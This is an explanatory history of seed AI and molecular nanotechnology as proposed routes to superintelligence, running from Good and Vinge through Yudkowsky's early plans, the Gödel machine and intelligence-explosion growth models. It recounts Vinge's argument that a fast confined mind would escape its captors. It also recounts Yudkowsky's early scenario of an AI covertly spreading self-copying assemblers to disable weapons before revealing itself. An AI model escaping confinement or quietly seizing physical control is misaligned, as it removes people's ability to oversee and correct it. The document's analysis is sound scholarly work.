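# Seed AI and Molecular Nanotechnology as Proposed Routes to Smarter-than-Human Intelligence

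## The proposal and where it came from

Around the year 2000, a small circle of writers combined two hypothetical technologies, seed AI and molecular nanotechnology, into one account of how smarter-than-human intelligence might come about. A seed AI is an artificial intelligence designed to understand and improve its own workings, and it may start out less intelligent than a person. Molecular nanotechnology is the proposed manufacture of complex objects by machines that place molecules or atoms at chosen positions. In the main version of the account, a seed AI rewrites itself until it passes human ability, then quickly works out how to build the molecular machines. In the reverse version, the machines come first, and people use them to make the greater intelligence.

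Most of these writers were transhumanists, who believe that people can and should use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, including ageing, death and the ceiling on human intelligence. Many transhumanists looked forward to (or feared) an event they called the Singularity, the creation of greater-than-human intelligence through technology.

That definition comes from the mathematician and science-fiction novelist Vernor Vinge, but the word "singularity" has also been used more loosely. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) quoted Stanislaw Ulam's recollection of a talk with John von Neumann about ever-accelerating progress and an approaching "essential singularity" in human history. Vinge thought that von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind, whereas he himself considered superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity. Some later writers applied the word to any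 radical social change that new technology, including nanotechnology, might bring, according to a 2014 version of Wikipedia's article *Technological singularity*.

### The machine that improves machines

In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped to found computer science, proposed that instead of writing a program to match an adult mind, people could write a simpler one, a "child machine", and educate it. He compared this process to evolution. The machine's starting structure corresponded to heredity, changes to that structure to mutation, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection, though Turing hoped the process would be faster than evolution. He also thought that a machine could, in the near future, observe the results of its own behaviour and modify its own programs to serve some purpose better. In his proposal, however,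 people, including the machine's teacher, would do most of the improving.

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing during the war, described how machines could improve without a human teacher. In "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine, in a passage Vinge quotes, as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the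 twentieth century ended.

Good's argument starts with a machine that is already better than every human at all intellectual work, including machine design. Building that first machine is a separate problem. The seed AI of 2000 was an attempt to start Good's loop with a less capable program, one that people might be able to write.

### The machine that places atoms

Accounts of the nanotechnology proposal usually start with "There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom", a talk that the physicist Richard Feynman gave to the American Physical Society in December 1959. Feynman asked why nobody could write the whole *Encyclopaedia Britannica* on the head of a pin. He imagined machine tools that make smaller tools, which make still smaller ones, and said he knew of no law of physics against arranging atoms one by one. He also suggested that very small parts could lead to cleverer computers. With wires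 a few dozen atoms thick, he said, a machine could hold millions of times as many elements as the room-sized computers of the day, and might then make judgements, such as choosing the best way to do a calculation.

K. Eric Drexler, an American engineer, turned the possibility into a programme in *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book about "assemblers", hypothetical programmable machines that would build things molecule by molecule. The book includes a chapter on artificial intelligence. Drexler expected automated design to bring assemblers closer, and assemblers to yield computers that think enormously faster than brains. He had therefore linked the two technologies in print fourteen years before anyone set out to build a seed AI as the first step. The later proposal differs in relying on a single program to improve itself, surpass its makers, and then develop the nanotechnology too.

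### Vinge and the Extropians

Vinge presented his essay in March 1993 at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. He listed four ways in which superhuman intelligence might arise. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent; large computer networks might do so together with their users; the interface between person and computer might become so close that the pair counts as superhuman; or biologists might improve the human brain. Three of the four depend on better hardware, and Vinge expected superhuman intelligence within about thirty years because hardware was improving steadily.

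Vinge argued for a runaway by comparing humans with animals. Animals can adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection works, because every trial has to happen in the real world. People can run trials in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought that a mind running such simulations at much higher speed would be as far above people as people are above the lower animals, and that it could create a still more intelligent successor in even less time.

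Vinge was less certain than his reputation suggests, and allowed that the Singularity might never happen. At a 1992 workshop on thinking machines, a minority of participants had conjectured that single neurons compute far more than most people believed, which might put the hardware of the day as much as ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. In that case, Vinge wrote, hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work needed for further improvement, leaving some very powerful computers but no runaway progress.

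Nanotechnology enters the argument through Drexler, not as one of Vinge's four routes. Vinge credited Drexler with "spectacular insights" about how far technical improvement may go. Drexler also expected superhuman intelligences before long, but argued that people could confine them and safely use what they produced. Vinge disagreed, and asked his readers to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly than they do. A year of the prisoner's thought would take about half a minute of the captors' time, and over some years of such thinking the prisoner would surely find a way out. Vinge called this kind of mind only "weakly" superhuman, since it is a human mind running faster. He guessed that a strongly superhuman mind would differ from ours in kind, and suggested that no amount of speed would give a dog human insight.

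Discussion took place mostly outside universities. One centre was the email list of the Extropians, a transhumanist group that formed in California in the late 1980s around Max More's magazine *Extropy*. Several people were working on the question at once. Daniel Clemmensen had written a short paper on the possible routes by April 1996. He later believed it was lost, until Broderick (2002) reposted a saved copy in *Paths to the Singularity*.

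In November of that year, seventeen-year-old Eliezer Yudkowsky joined in. *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1996) announced two web pages to the list. One offered an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was to reach the Singularity as fast as possible. The other stated what he called Algernon's Law, that any simple enhancement of the human mind is a net evolutionary disadvantage. The reasoning behind such a law is that if an easy change to the brain made people smarter without drawbacks, evolution would probably have found it. In a 1998 message, *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky explained what had prompted his interest. He had borrowed Vinge's *True Names* from a library and read a sentence about history reaching "a kind of singularity". He recalled thinking at once that Vinge was right, and that he now knew how he would spend the rest of his life.

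In *SITE: Singularity Analysis* the same year, Yudkowsky also advertised a set of essays answering writers who disagreed with him, including More, Vinge, the economist Robin Hanson and the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

### From a plan to an institute

*The Plan to Singularity*, a book-length strategy published on 1 January 2000, gave two definitions of the Singularity (Yudkowsky, 2000). The "old" one was Vinge's, the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. The one Yudkowsky set as a goal also required that this intelligence be powerful enough to avert catastrophe and carry matters forward from there. A brilliant program that could only answer questions would meet Vinge's definition but not Yudkowsky's goal. Because the goal included physical power, the plan needed something like nanotechnology from the start.

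Yudkowsky also considered nanotechnology the technology most likely to wipe out humanity, and he wanted a self-improving AI finished before anyone could use nanotechnology in a war. He planned to release the core of an AI as open-source software, let an industry grow around it, and use that industry's skills and profits to support a final project, code-named Elisson, which would produce the self-improving mind. *The Singularitarian Principles*, which he published the same day, defined a Singularitarian as someone who thinks the technological creation of greater-than-human intelligence desirable "and who works to that end".

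Yudkowsky soon abandoned the idea of an open-source industry. He, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins incorporated the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. By September, Yudkowsky had marked large parts of the plan obsolete. He now believed a private team could write a seed AI with fewer resources than he had supposed. The institute's tax filings gave its purpose as creating "a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence".

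The two technologies shared an audience in these years. In May 2000 Yudkowsky rushed out a new version of his design essay, *Coding a Transhuman AI*, in time for a gathering of the Foresight Institute, the nanotechnology organization that Drexler chaired. A year later Drexler wrote a few words of praise for the front of the Singularity Institute's main publication, a near-book-length work on how to make an AI benevolent.

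*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) states the connection between seed AI and nanotechnology most directly. In its default scenario, a single seed AI becomes superintelligent and "reaches extreme heights of technology—including nanotechnology" in the shortest time that physical processes allow. The first self-modifying mind to pass human level could then have nearly absolute physical power over the world. Yudkowsky wanted this mind to serve as a "Transition Guide", which would develop nanotechnology safely and guide humanity through whatever came next.

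Yudkowsky had two separate reasons for assuming so much power. The first is an engineer's caution. He points out that a company deciding whether a toll bridge will be profitable should assume light traffic, while the engineer who has to keep the bridge up should assume far more traffic than anyone expects, most of it heavy trucks. Similarly, someone designing a benevolent AI should assume that it will improve itself within weeks or hours and have its own nanotechnology, because a design that stays safe under those conditions will probably stay safe under milder ones. This reasoning holds even if the scenario is unlikely, though perhaps not if it is impossible. His second reason is that he says he thinks an extremely rapid rise is the most likely outcome, a forecast that needs support from computer science and physics.

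The institute has since reversed its aim. It has called itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since 2013, and in a January 2024 strategy update it explained that its founders had wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this was completely wrong once he studied the problem, and around 2003 the institute turned to making such systems safe. MIRI now expects human extinction by default if companies succeed in building smarter-than-human AI, and on its website it calls for a stop to all AI development until someone has solved the safety problem.

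### The proposal as a chain of premises

Stripped of its plans for software and fundraising, the proposal comes to four claims.

1. A program below human level can improve its own design.
2. The gains compound, and carry the program past human level.
3. The resulting mind can design molecular machinery and get it built quickly with modest equipment.
4. That machinery supplies computing power and physical capacity far beyond ours.

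The first claim goes beyond Good, who began with a machine already better than its designers. Yudkowsky wanted a program "initially dumber than human" that redesigns itself to become more intelligent, then uses that intelligence for the next redesign. He relied on the same loop for the second claim. Near human level, he argued, each gain in efficiency would make the program better at finding the next, so it was very unlikely to stop at roughly human ability. If he was wrong, he wrote, the institute would have to announce a human-equivalent AI to the public and hope for the best.

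He distinguished the intelligence needed to take over leadership of the project from the intelligence needed to create what he called "rapid infrastructure", meaning nanotechnology. He thought the program would very probably cross both thresholds at nearly the same time. He proposed that the institute keep a small laboratory in its basement with a scanning tunnelling microscope, a DNA sequencer and a machine for synthesizing proteins. With that equipment, he expected full molecular nanotechnology within days. He said he was no expert on the subject and "could be totally off base".

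The fourth and last claim is about what the machinery would do. Yudkowsky imagined assemblers spreading quietly and copying themselves until there were enough to disable nuclear weapons and stop riots, at which point the new mind could safely reveal itself. Molecular machinery could also make computers. This links the fourth claim back to the second, because a mind that can manufacture its own hardware has another way to become more intelligent.

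Each claim assumes the earlier ones, so the probability of the whole is the product of four conditional probabilities. If each step had an 80 per cent chance of success given that the earlier ones succeeded, the full chain would have about a 41 per cent chance. The consequences of failure depend on which step fails. If self-improvement stops below human level, the result is a useful piece of software. If a superhuman mind appears but cannot get molecular machines built, Vinge's Singularity has still happened, but the mind must work through human laboratories, companies and governments. Yudkowsky described that situation as the cautious futurist's assumption, in which an AI operates inside the existing economy and balance of power and has to cooperate with people to succeed.

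### If nanotechnology comes first

In the reverse route, human engineers develop molecular nanotechnology without superhuman help, then use it to create greater intelligence. They might build computers so powerful that AI becomes much easier, which takes Feynman's suggestion much further. They might also scan a brain in enough detail to run it as software, connect brains to computers, or improve brains directly. Vinge had already seen an obstacle to connecting brains to computers, because a fast link into the optic nerve would need an enormous web of electrodes placed "with exquisite precision". Machines that work at the scale of molecules are an obvious candidate for placing them.

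Yudkowsky hoped nanotechnology would not arrive before AI, but he prepared for that possibility at length. In the table of contents he sent to the Extropians in *SITE: The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000), the longest section is "If nanotech comes first", at 28 kilobytes, compared with seven for the section on the AI's own ascent.

The order in which the two technologies arrive determines what people must design themselves. If seed AI comes first, people have to write a program that can improve itself, and they can leave the design of molecular machines to a mind better than theirs. If nanotechnology comes first, people must design the machines themselves and live for a time without a greater intelligence to manage them. By Vinge's definition, that period would not be a Singularity, and he expected it to bring only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

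## What counts as a seed AI

Yudkowsky coined the term "seed AI". In *Re: AI*, Yudkowsky (1999) defined it as an AI that understands its own source code (the program text that programmers read and write) and can rewrite both that code and its own architecture. It would keep redesigning itself until it reached the limits of its hardware or became able to create nanotechnology.

Yudkowsky (2002) gave a fuller account three years later in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, which was not printed until 2007. He described a seed AI as an AI "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". In recursive self-improvement, AI systems produce better AI systems, which are then better at producing the next ones. Because the definition requires that the AI be designed for this, a program can be a seed AI before it has improved anything, and a program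 that merely happens to alter itself is not one.

Yudkowsky thought a program would need some general intelligence before it could make useful changes to itself, so he did not mean something small and simple that grows by itself, as the name "seed AI" suggests. He warned that recursive self-improvement was "not a cheap way to achieve AI". In a mailing-list message, *Re: AI: This is how we do it*, Yudkowsky (2002) guessed that 80 per cent of the effort of building a seed AI would go into general intelligence, 10 per cent into self-improvement and 10 per cent into making the AI benevolent.

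Later definitions exclude human help. Alignment Forum's *Seed AI*, a community wiki entry, defines a seed AI as one that rewrites its own source code "without human intervention" while keeping its original goals. Yudkowsky's definition allows human help, since he expected programmers to do nearly all the improving for a long time, with the AI's share growing as it became more capable.

### The architecture Yudkowsky expected

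Yudkowsky described the human mind as a "supersystem", a set of specialized parts that depend on one another. He sorted the parts into five levels: code (or neurons, in a brain), sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. He blamed the failures of AI research on "physics envy", the hope that one simple principle would explain all of intelligence. A seed AI would therefore need a great deal of careful human design.

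A seed AI would be built in the opposite order from evolution, which produced very complex animals first and added general intelligence last. Programmers could begin with a crude but complete mind and use whatever intelligence it had to help build the rest. *Milestones for GISAI* (Yudkowsky 2001), which discusses Yudkowsky's design document *General Intelligence and Seed AI*, lists two early milestones. The first is that the parts work in isolation, and the second is that they all work together to produce a single "choreographed" thought. The designers would have worked out beforehand exactly how that thought would come about.

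An AI would gain little from access to its source code if it did not know what the code was for. Yudkowsky expected programmers to start the AI on small parts of itself, explaining the purpose of each part and supplying a clear measure of performance. He described four stages of understanding. At the lowest, the AI can rearrange code without changing the method the code carries out.

At the next stage, the AI can identify what a piece of code is meant to do. Yudkowsky's example is a stack, a store from which a program always takes the most recently added item. A programmer can build a stack from a row of adjacent memory cells or from scattered cells that each point to the next. An AI at this stage would recognize that both serve the same purpose and could replace one with the other. Yudkowsky thought the AI of 2002 could not work this out unaided.

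An AI at the third stage can connect a measure of its own thinking, such as how quickly it retrieves a concept, to the method responsible, so it can invent and test alternatives. At the fourth stage, it understands how its code produces its intelligence as a whole, and can invent a new kind of mental process and integrate it with the existing ones. Yudkowsky added that an AI able to invent a method may not be able to invent a better one than the programmers did.

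### A sense for code

The most unusual component was to be a sensory modality for code, or "codic cortex", by analogy with the visual cortex. Human programmers read a program line by line and reason about what it should do, which Yudkowsky compared to a blind painter working one pixel at a time. In *What is a codic cortex?*, Yudkowsky (2000) proposed that an AI should instead perceive a whole program at once, up to the limits of its working memory. It would notice small features first, then larger ones, and finally general qualities such as whether the program divides cleanly into modules.

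He suggested that one way to build such a sense would be to run each line of a program on perhaps a hundred typical inputs and a thousand random ones, giving a statistical picture of what the line does. If a line followed a reference to stored data without checking that the data existed, the AI would notice this much as an eye notices an edge, and could then consider whether the missing check mattered.

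Yudkowsky denied that a compiler, which translates source code into processor instructions, has a sense of this kind. He also denied that Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, has one. Deep Blue examined enormous numbers of positions, but as he understood its design, it would not notice a pattern that recurred across them. A sensory modality has to belong to a larger mind that forms concepts from what the sense picks up. Yudkowsky argued that an AI with a codic modality might surpass people at programming while remaining well below them in general intelligence, and so might start improving itself early.

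### The advantages he claimed over evolved minds

The sense for code is the first of ten advantages that Yudkowsky thought an artificial mind could have over a human one. He framed them as advantages of minds in general, to separate them from the question of whether anyone could build such a mind. Two others also concern access to the mind's own workings. People can think about their thoughts, but they cannot observe themselves forming a memory or directing their attention, and they cannot adjust individual neurons. An AI with better introspection could identify a process that was performing badly and change it. It could also combine deliberate thinking with automatic processing, for instance by writing a short program and using the output as part of its intuition, or by applying careful thought to a task, such as forming a concept, that a human brain does automatically.

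Four more advantages come from hardware. An AI can add more computers, whereas a human brain has a fixed upper size. Yudkowsky noted that human ancestors took about five million years to increase the capacity of the prefrontal cortex sixfold relative to other primates. At one doubling every eighteen months, computer hardware gains as much in 3.9 years. An AI could also share thoughts and skills directly with other AIs, so a project might combine its hardware into one large mind, whereas people would have to work as a committee. Computers can record each step of a process and copy data without loss, which makes it easier to trace the effects of a change. They also perform long sequences of steps very fast. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while processors of the time already performed billions of steps a second, a ratio of roughly ten million to one. An AI would have to use much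 of that speed to imitate the brain's parallel processing, but simple, routine thinking could still run far faster than a person's.

Two of the advantages come from not having evolved. Evolution cannot make several changes at once if each would be harmful without the others. The genetic code, for example, uses 64 three-letter "words" to specify only 20 amino acids and a stop signal. Giving a redundant word a new meaning would expand the range of possible proteins, but it would also damage nearly everything already built with that word unless millions of other changes happened at the same time. A programmer, by contrast, can rename something throughout a program in one edit. An AI would also be free of evolved drives that conflict with its aims. Yudkowsky wrote that people would like a volume control on boredom when they do their taxes. An AI with one could patiently refine parts of itself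 that no human programmer would bother with.

A commentator in Foresight Institute's *singularity and the codic cortex* disputed the point about boredom, arguing that insects and simple programs do not get bored but almost any intelligent mind, human or machine, probably would. Yudkowsky had himself cautioned that a real AI might lack the strengths of ordinary software, since it would be no more like a computer program than a person is like a cell. His claim requires only that the AI's boredom be adjustable, but that depends on the AI having access to its own workings, as do several other items on the list.

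The tenth advantage is recursive self-improvement. Once the AI has improved one of its components, that component is partly its own work, and any later gain in its intelligence may let it improve the component again. Yudkowsky called this "self-encapsulation". If the AI has taken over only a few small parts, the effect is slight, and the programmers' work still matters far more. He also listed advantages for humans, whose brains had more raw computing power than any supercomputer of 2002 and were, in his words, "proven software".

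### Learning, modifying and improving

A program can change without being a seed AI. As users mark messages, a spam filter adjusts its estimates of which words indicate spam. Its learning procedure stays the same, and it doesn't need to modify its own code.

For programs that do change themselves, Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, distinguished three levels:

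- **Self-modification** changes a program's code without making the program better. Some computer viruses rewrite themselves in this way to escape detection, while continuing to do exactly what they did before.
- **Self-improvement** makes the program perform better, usually by adjusting it within a design that stays fixed. The easy gains come early, and returns then diminish.
- **Recursive self-improvement** makes the program better at improving. Only a program at this level could replace its original method with a fundamentally different one, and do so many times over.

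Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, knew of no working software at the third level in 2015. He also pointed out that it is hard to tell whether a general-purpose program has improved. A sorting program that gives the same answers in half the time is plainly better, but a general intelligence may get better at one kind of problem and worse at another. Its designers therefore need an overall measure of intelligence, and he suggested IQ tests adapted for machines.

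Yampolskiy argued that a system that buys more memory runs better but is no better at improving itself, whereas one that engineers a faster type of memory might qualify as a seed AI. This is stricter than Yudkowsky's list, which counts absorbing hardware as a benefit in its own right. The two positions are compatible if the extra hardware makes the AI a better designer, which has to be established case by case.

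Creating a mind as capable as one's own is also different from creating a more capable one. J. S. Hall pointed out in 2007 that if people can eventually create a mind as capable as their own, that mind should be able to create another of the same level. It does not follow that either mind could keep improving itself without limit.

### Four hard cases

A seed AI would have to discover new ways to improve itself, which an optimizing compiler does not do. Such a compiler rearranges programs to run faster, and it can be run on its own source code. In an illustration from Yampolskiy, the compiler might become 20 per cent more efficient on the first pass and 3 per cent more on the second, then stop improving after a few more passes. The later passes use the improved compiler, but it has the same techniques as the old one, so it works faster but finds hardly any new places to apply them.

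A program that tunes its own settings is harder to classify. Suppose it tries different learning rates, which control how strongly each new example changes what it has learned, and keeps the one that works best. If one component tunes another but stays the same itself, the process is not recursive. If the program also tunes the tuner, it gets better at improving, at least by the letter of the definition. Yudkowsky described a stage of self-improvement at which more computing power sometimes brings further gains, but each equal step takes exponentially more of it and the kinds of improvement available never change. A program that can only adjust settings its designers thought of stays at that stage, so it belongs at Yampolskiy's second level with a small recursive element.

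Biological evolution produced human intelligence without understanding anything, so it might look like the best precedent for a seed AI. Yudkowsky thought otherwise. He called evolution "weakly self-improving", because an improver of roughly constant power works on a growing stock of material, in this case genes. Earlier adaptations open the way to later ones, and progress can accelerate, but mutation and selection do not become any cleverer. He said the same of human culture, in which brains that have hardly changed add to a growing stock of knowledge. In a "strongly" self-improving process, gains in the material feed back into the improver's own intelligence. (Yampolskiy uses "weak" and "strong" for his second and third levels, which do not match Yudkowsky's terms exactly.)

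Some organisms evolve bodies and genomes that make later mutations more likely to be useful. Yudkowsky acknowledged this "evolution of evolvability", which makes evolution harder to distinguish from a seed AI because the process does in some sense get better at improving. But evolution cannot plan two changes together or anticipate what a change will do, so it is clearly not a seed AI under the 2002 definition, which requires design and self-understanding.

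The most important case today is a laboratory whose models write the training code for their successors. People choose the goals and check the results, and the improved system is a new model, so no single program rewrites itself. Yampolskiy considered such mixed teams and called the process "indirect" recursive improvement, as opposed to "direct" improvement, in which the system makes every modification itself. He hesitated to call the practice as it stood in 2015 self-improvement, because the scientists did the real work and were not getting any smarter.

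That objection weakens as models take over more of the work. Yudkowsky described the intermediate stages: the AI contributes almost nothing, then handles a few components, then does a significant share of the work while progress still depends on the programmers' creativity, and then makes the same kinds of improvement as the programmers but less well. A laboratory can pass through all these stages without having a seed AI in his sense. Its work is recursive if each new model makes the laboratory better at producing the next one. In that case, the laboratory as a whole, including its people and computers, is improving itself.

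### The Gödel machine

The strictest formal version of a self-improving program is the Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how a formal system can contain statements about itself. The machine may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is worth making.

1. The designers write a starting program with two parts. A solver acts in the world and collects reward, and a searcher looks for mathematical proofs.
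2. They give the searcher a set of axioms, statements that it may assume. The axioms describe the hardware, the time each operation takes, what the designers know about the environment, and how to calculate reward. They also describe the entire starting program, including the searcher.
3. While the solver works, the searcher generates possible rewrites and tries to prove theorems about them.
4. For each rewrite it seeks a proof that *U*(switch now) > *U*(carry on). Here *U* is expected utility, the total reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life. The right-hand side includes the benefit of searching for longer and perhaps finding a better rewrite later.
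5. If the searcher finds such a proof, the machine installs the rewrite, which may replace the solver, the searcher or both. Until then, the existing program continues.

The comparison in step 4 gives the Gödel machine its main guarantee. The right-hand side includes the value of waiting, so the comparison accounts for both the risk of rejecting a good change while waiting for a better one and the risk of accepting a small gain that blocks a larger one. If the axioms are true, every rewrite the machine makes raises expected utility and is also better than waiting for another. Schmidhuber called such a rewrite globally optimal.

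The same theorem covers changes to the machine's way of improving itself. A new searcher has to pass the same test as a new solver, so the designers don't need a second program to judge the first, or a third to judge the second. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) describes this as all the higher levels collapsing into one.

The machine may never change, because its starting program runs forever if the searcher finds no proof. The guarantee does not hold if the axioms are false, and a machine with a badly chosen measure of reward will pursue it with provable efficiency.

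Finding proofs is the practical obstacle. Yampolskiy groups the Gödel machine with brute-force methods, which in principle search all code up to some length for a version that is provably better. He judged such methods infeasible, and the number of candidates explains why. A string of 1,000 bits can store only 125 characters of ordinary text, yet there are about 10^301 such strings. The search can use cleverer orderings than plain enumeration, but a useful rewrite of a complex program is much longer than 1,000 bits, and its proof is likely to be longer still.

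There is also a limit in principle. Zhang and colleagues prove that no general procedure can decide, for every program and every proposed change, whether the change is an improvement, so the machine will miss some good rewrites however long it searches. Most of what engineers know about good changes also comes from evidence rather than proof. A team that alters a speech recognizer tests it on thousands of recordings, and a better score is good evidence that the new version will do better on other recordings. Proving this would require axioms about how people speak. Practical systems inspired by Schmidhuber, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, still rewrite themselves but use tests instead of proofs.

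The Alignment Forum's entry treats the Gödel machine as a rigorous specification of a seed AI. That description fits the machine's rule for accepting changes, but the machine differs greatly from what Yudkowsky had in mind. It can start with no general intelligence, and its searcher need not understand a rewrite beyond checking a proof. Yudkowsky relied on the AI's understanding to find good changes among the many bad ones, and the Gödel machine has no comparable understanding unless its designers build it in.

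### When nobody can read the design

The leading AI systems of 2026 fit neither picture. A large language model, which learns to predict text and can then write prose or computer programs, has source code, but that code mostly specifies how to multiply and add long lists of numbers. The model's abilities lie in its weights, billions of numbers that an automatic training process has adjusted little by little. No programmer chose them for reasons that could be documented. Researchers can trace some of what happens inside the model, but nobody, including the model, can read the weights as a programmer reads source code.

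Yudkowsky insisted in *The Plan to Singularity* that AI would take brilliant design and could not come from a few simple principles and a lot of hardware. Language models came about in close to the opposite way. Their builders made many clever design choices, but they got most of the models' abilities by applying one general learning method to enormous amounts of text with enormous computing power.

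He was closer to right in expecting machines to take readily to programming. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's best model in March 2024 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes, and two years later another of its models could complete tasks that take a person twelve hours. These models' ability came from training rather than from a hand-built sense for code, and it works on programs that people can read, not on the models' own weights.

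Zhang and colleagues argue that this gap prevents language models from improving themselves without outside help. In their view, a system can modify itself completely only if it can recover an adequate description of its own relevant structure, though not necessarily a copy of every weight. They find that present models have only "quasi-introspection", meaning that they can monitor and judge their own behaviour to some extent but lack full access to what produces it. They place almost all current self-improving systems at Yampolskiy's second level and find no deployed system that has convincingly reached the third. They concede that their mathematics alone does not establish this, and that it is partly an assessment of today's architectures.

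Programs built around language models can change at several layers. Zhang and colleagues distinguish a system's prompts, its stored memories and skills, its weights, and its "scaffolding", the ordinary software that calls the model and gives it tools. Scaffolding is source code, so a model that rewrites it is doing something that resembles the self-modification Yudkowsky described. But much of the system's ability is in the weights, which rewriting the scaffolding doesn't change.

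Training a successor avoids the problem because no one has to understand the weights. A model can write training code, select data and run experiments, and then compare the new model with the old. This process is more like Turing's child machine, with an older machine as the teacher, than like a mind editing its own design. It also fits Yampolskiy's description of a system with some scientific competence that engineers and tests its own replacement, an approach he contrasted with brute-force search. He noted that if most of a program's code changes between generations, it is unclear what the "self" in self-improvement refers to, and he suggested thinking instead of a system that tries to create a different and better system to pursue the same goals.

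Much of Yudkowsky's list still applies after this change. Models can use more hardware, run many copies and work through dull tasks at speed. But they mostly lack the introspection and understanding of their own design that he wanted a seed AI to have from early on. This makes unwanted changes to goals harder to detect. A mind that understood its own design might check a rewrite for such changes, but a model that trains a successor has to infer the successor's goals largely from its behaviour.

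The cycle also takes longer. A seed AI could change one of its components and think better immediately, but improvements to a successor arrive only after a training run, which takes time and a great deal of computing power. The process can still be recursive, as long as each model is better than the last at producing the next.

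## Whether self-improvement speeds itself up

A laboratory can improve itself recursively and still make slower progress every year if the difficulty of finding further improvements grows faster than its models' ability to find them. The proposal's second premise, that gains compound and carry the program past human level, therefore needs separate support. Early supporters argued for it with short calculations.

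### Doublings that take half as long

Yudkowsky (1996), in *Nanotechnology*, made one such argument in an email. He argued that computers double in power every eighteen *subjective* months, meaning months as the researchers experience them. He concluded that computing power goes to infinity three years after computers match human researchers.

The three years are the sum of a series. Once computers do the research at human speed, the first doubling takes 18 months. The new computers run the same researchers twice as fast, so the next 18 months of research take nine months, and the 18 after that take four and a half. The sum is 18 + 9 + 4.5 + … = 36 months, which contain infinitely many doublings. Yudkowsky estimated that the brain performs 10^17 operations a second and that the computers of 1996 performed 10^12. Closing that gap takes about 17 doublings, or 25 years, and he dated the Singularity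 to around 2025.

In the same message he called these arguments "totally implausible". He said they were too optimistic, because a dish of bacteria also keeps doubling but does not outweigh the world in four days, and too pessimistic, because bacteria can't think.

The idea was at least eleven years old by then. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) imagined people spending a fixed sum each year on artificial computer scientists. In his model, the price of computing falls at a rate proportional to the number of computer scientists, human and artificial, so the same sum buys more artificial ones each year. For any positive level of spending, his equations give an infinite research community after a finite time. This takes 4.6 years if a year's money would at first buy a machine community as large as the human one, 11.1 years with a tenth of that money, and 21.5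 years with a hundredth. Solomonoff warned that infinities like this usually mean the equations have stopped being valid, but he still thought a hundredfold growth in about eleven years very likely.

Yudkowsky's version reaches infinity because of three assumptions, and changing any one of them changes the outcome.

- **Faster computers speed up the whole of research.** Suppose each doubling also needs three months in a factory, which faster thinking can't shorten. The doublings then take 21, 12, 7.5 and 5.25 months and settle towards three. Growth is very fast, but it never reaches infinity.
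- **Every doubling takes the same amount of thought.** If each one takes twice as much thought as the one before, the extra difficulty exactly cancels the extra speed, and every doubling takes 18 months. If each takes one and a half times as much, the series still has a finite sum, but of six years.
- **The doublings can go on for ever.** If physics allows only twenty more, computing power rises about a millionfold in just under three years and then stops.

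Yudkowsky later examined the first assumption. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a post from his 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, he asked what would happen if Intel's chip engineers had only 1998 computers. He thought it badly wrong to expect their progress to slow to its 1998 pace. The engineers use computers as tools but do most of their thinking with brains, which don't get faster when chips do. The 1996 series applies only when the researchers run on the hardware they are improving.

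### Adding diminishing returns

Economists have a standard way to handle the second assumption. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces it to a theory of growth that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, that is, how much useful work it gets out of a given stock of chips, and let L be the amount of research labour. Then

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

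Here δ is a constant for each researcher's productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, measures returns to effort. Twice as many researchers working at once usually make less than twice the progress, because they duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out.

With a fixed number of human researchers and β above zero, A grows ever more slowly in percentage terms. But if AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, more efficient software means more research labour, and L becomes proportional to A. Substituting this and collecting the constants into k gives

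(dA/dt)/A = k · A^(λ−β)

The left-hand side is the growth rate. It rises as the software improves if λ is larger than β, and falls if λ is smaller. Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table shows three cases in which λ is 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months.

| β | First four doublings (months) | Tenth doubling (months) | Time for ten doublings, a 1,024-fold gain |
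|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12, 10.4, 9.1, 7.9 | 3.4 | 70 months |
| 1.0 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 12 | 120 months |
| 1.2 | 12, 13.8, 15.8, 18.2 | 42 | 242 months |

With β at 0.8, each doubling takes about 87 per cent as long as the one before, and the whole infinite series takes about 93 months. The first ten doublings take about 70 months, the next ten about 17, and all the rest about six. With β at 1.2, each doubling takes about 15 per cent longer than the one before. Progress never stops, but the second ten doublings, which multiply capability by another thousand, take about 80 years. AI does all of the research in both cases, but only the first produces an explosion, so full automation is not enough by itself.

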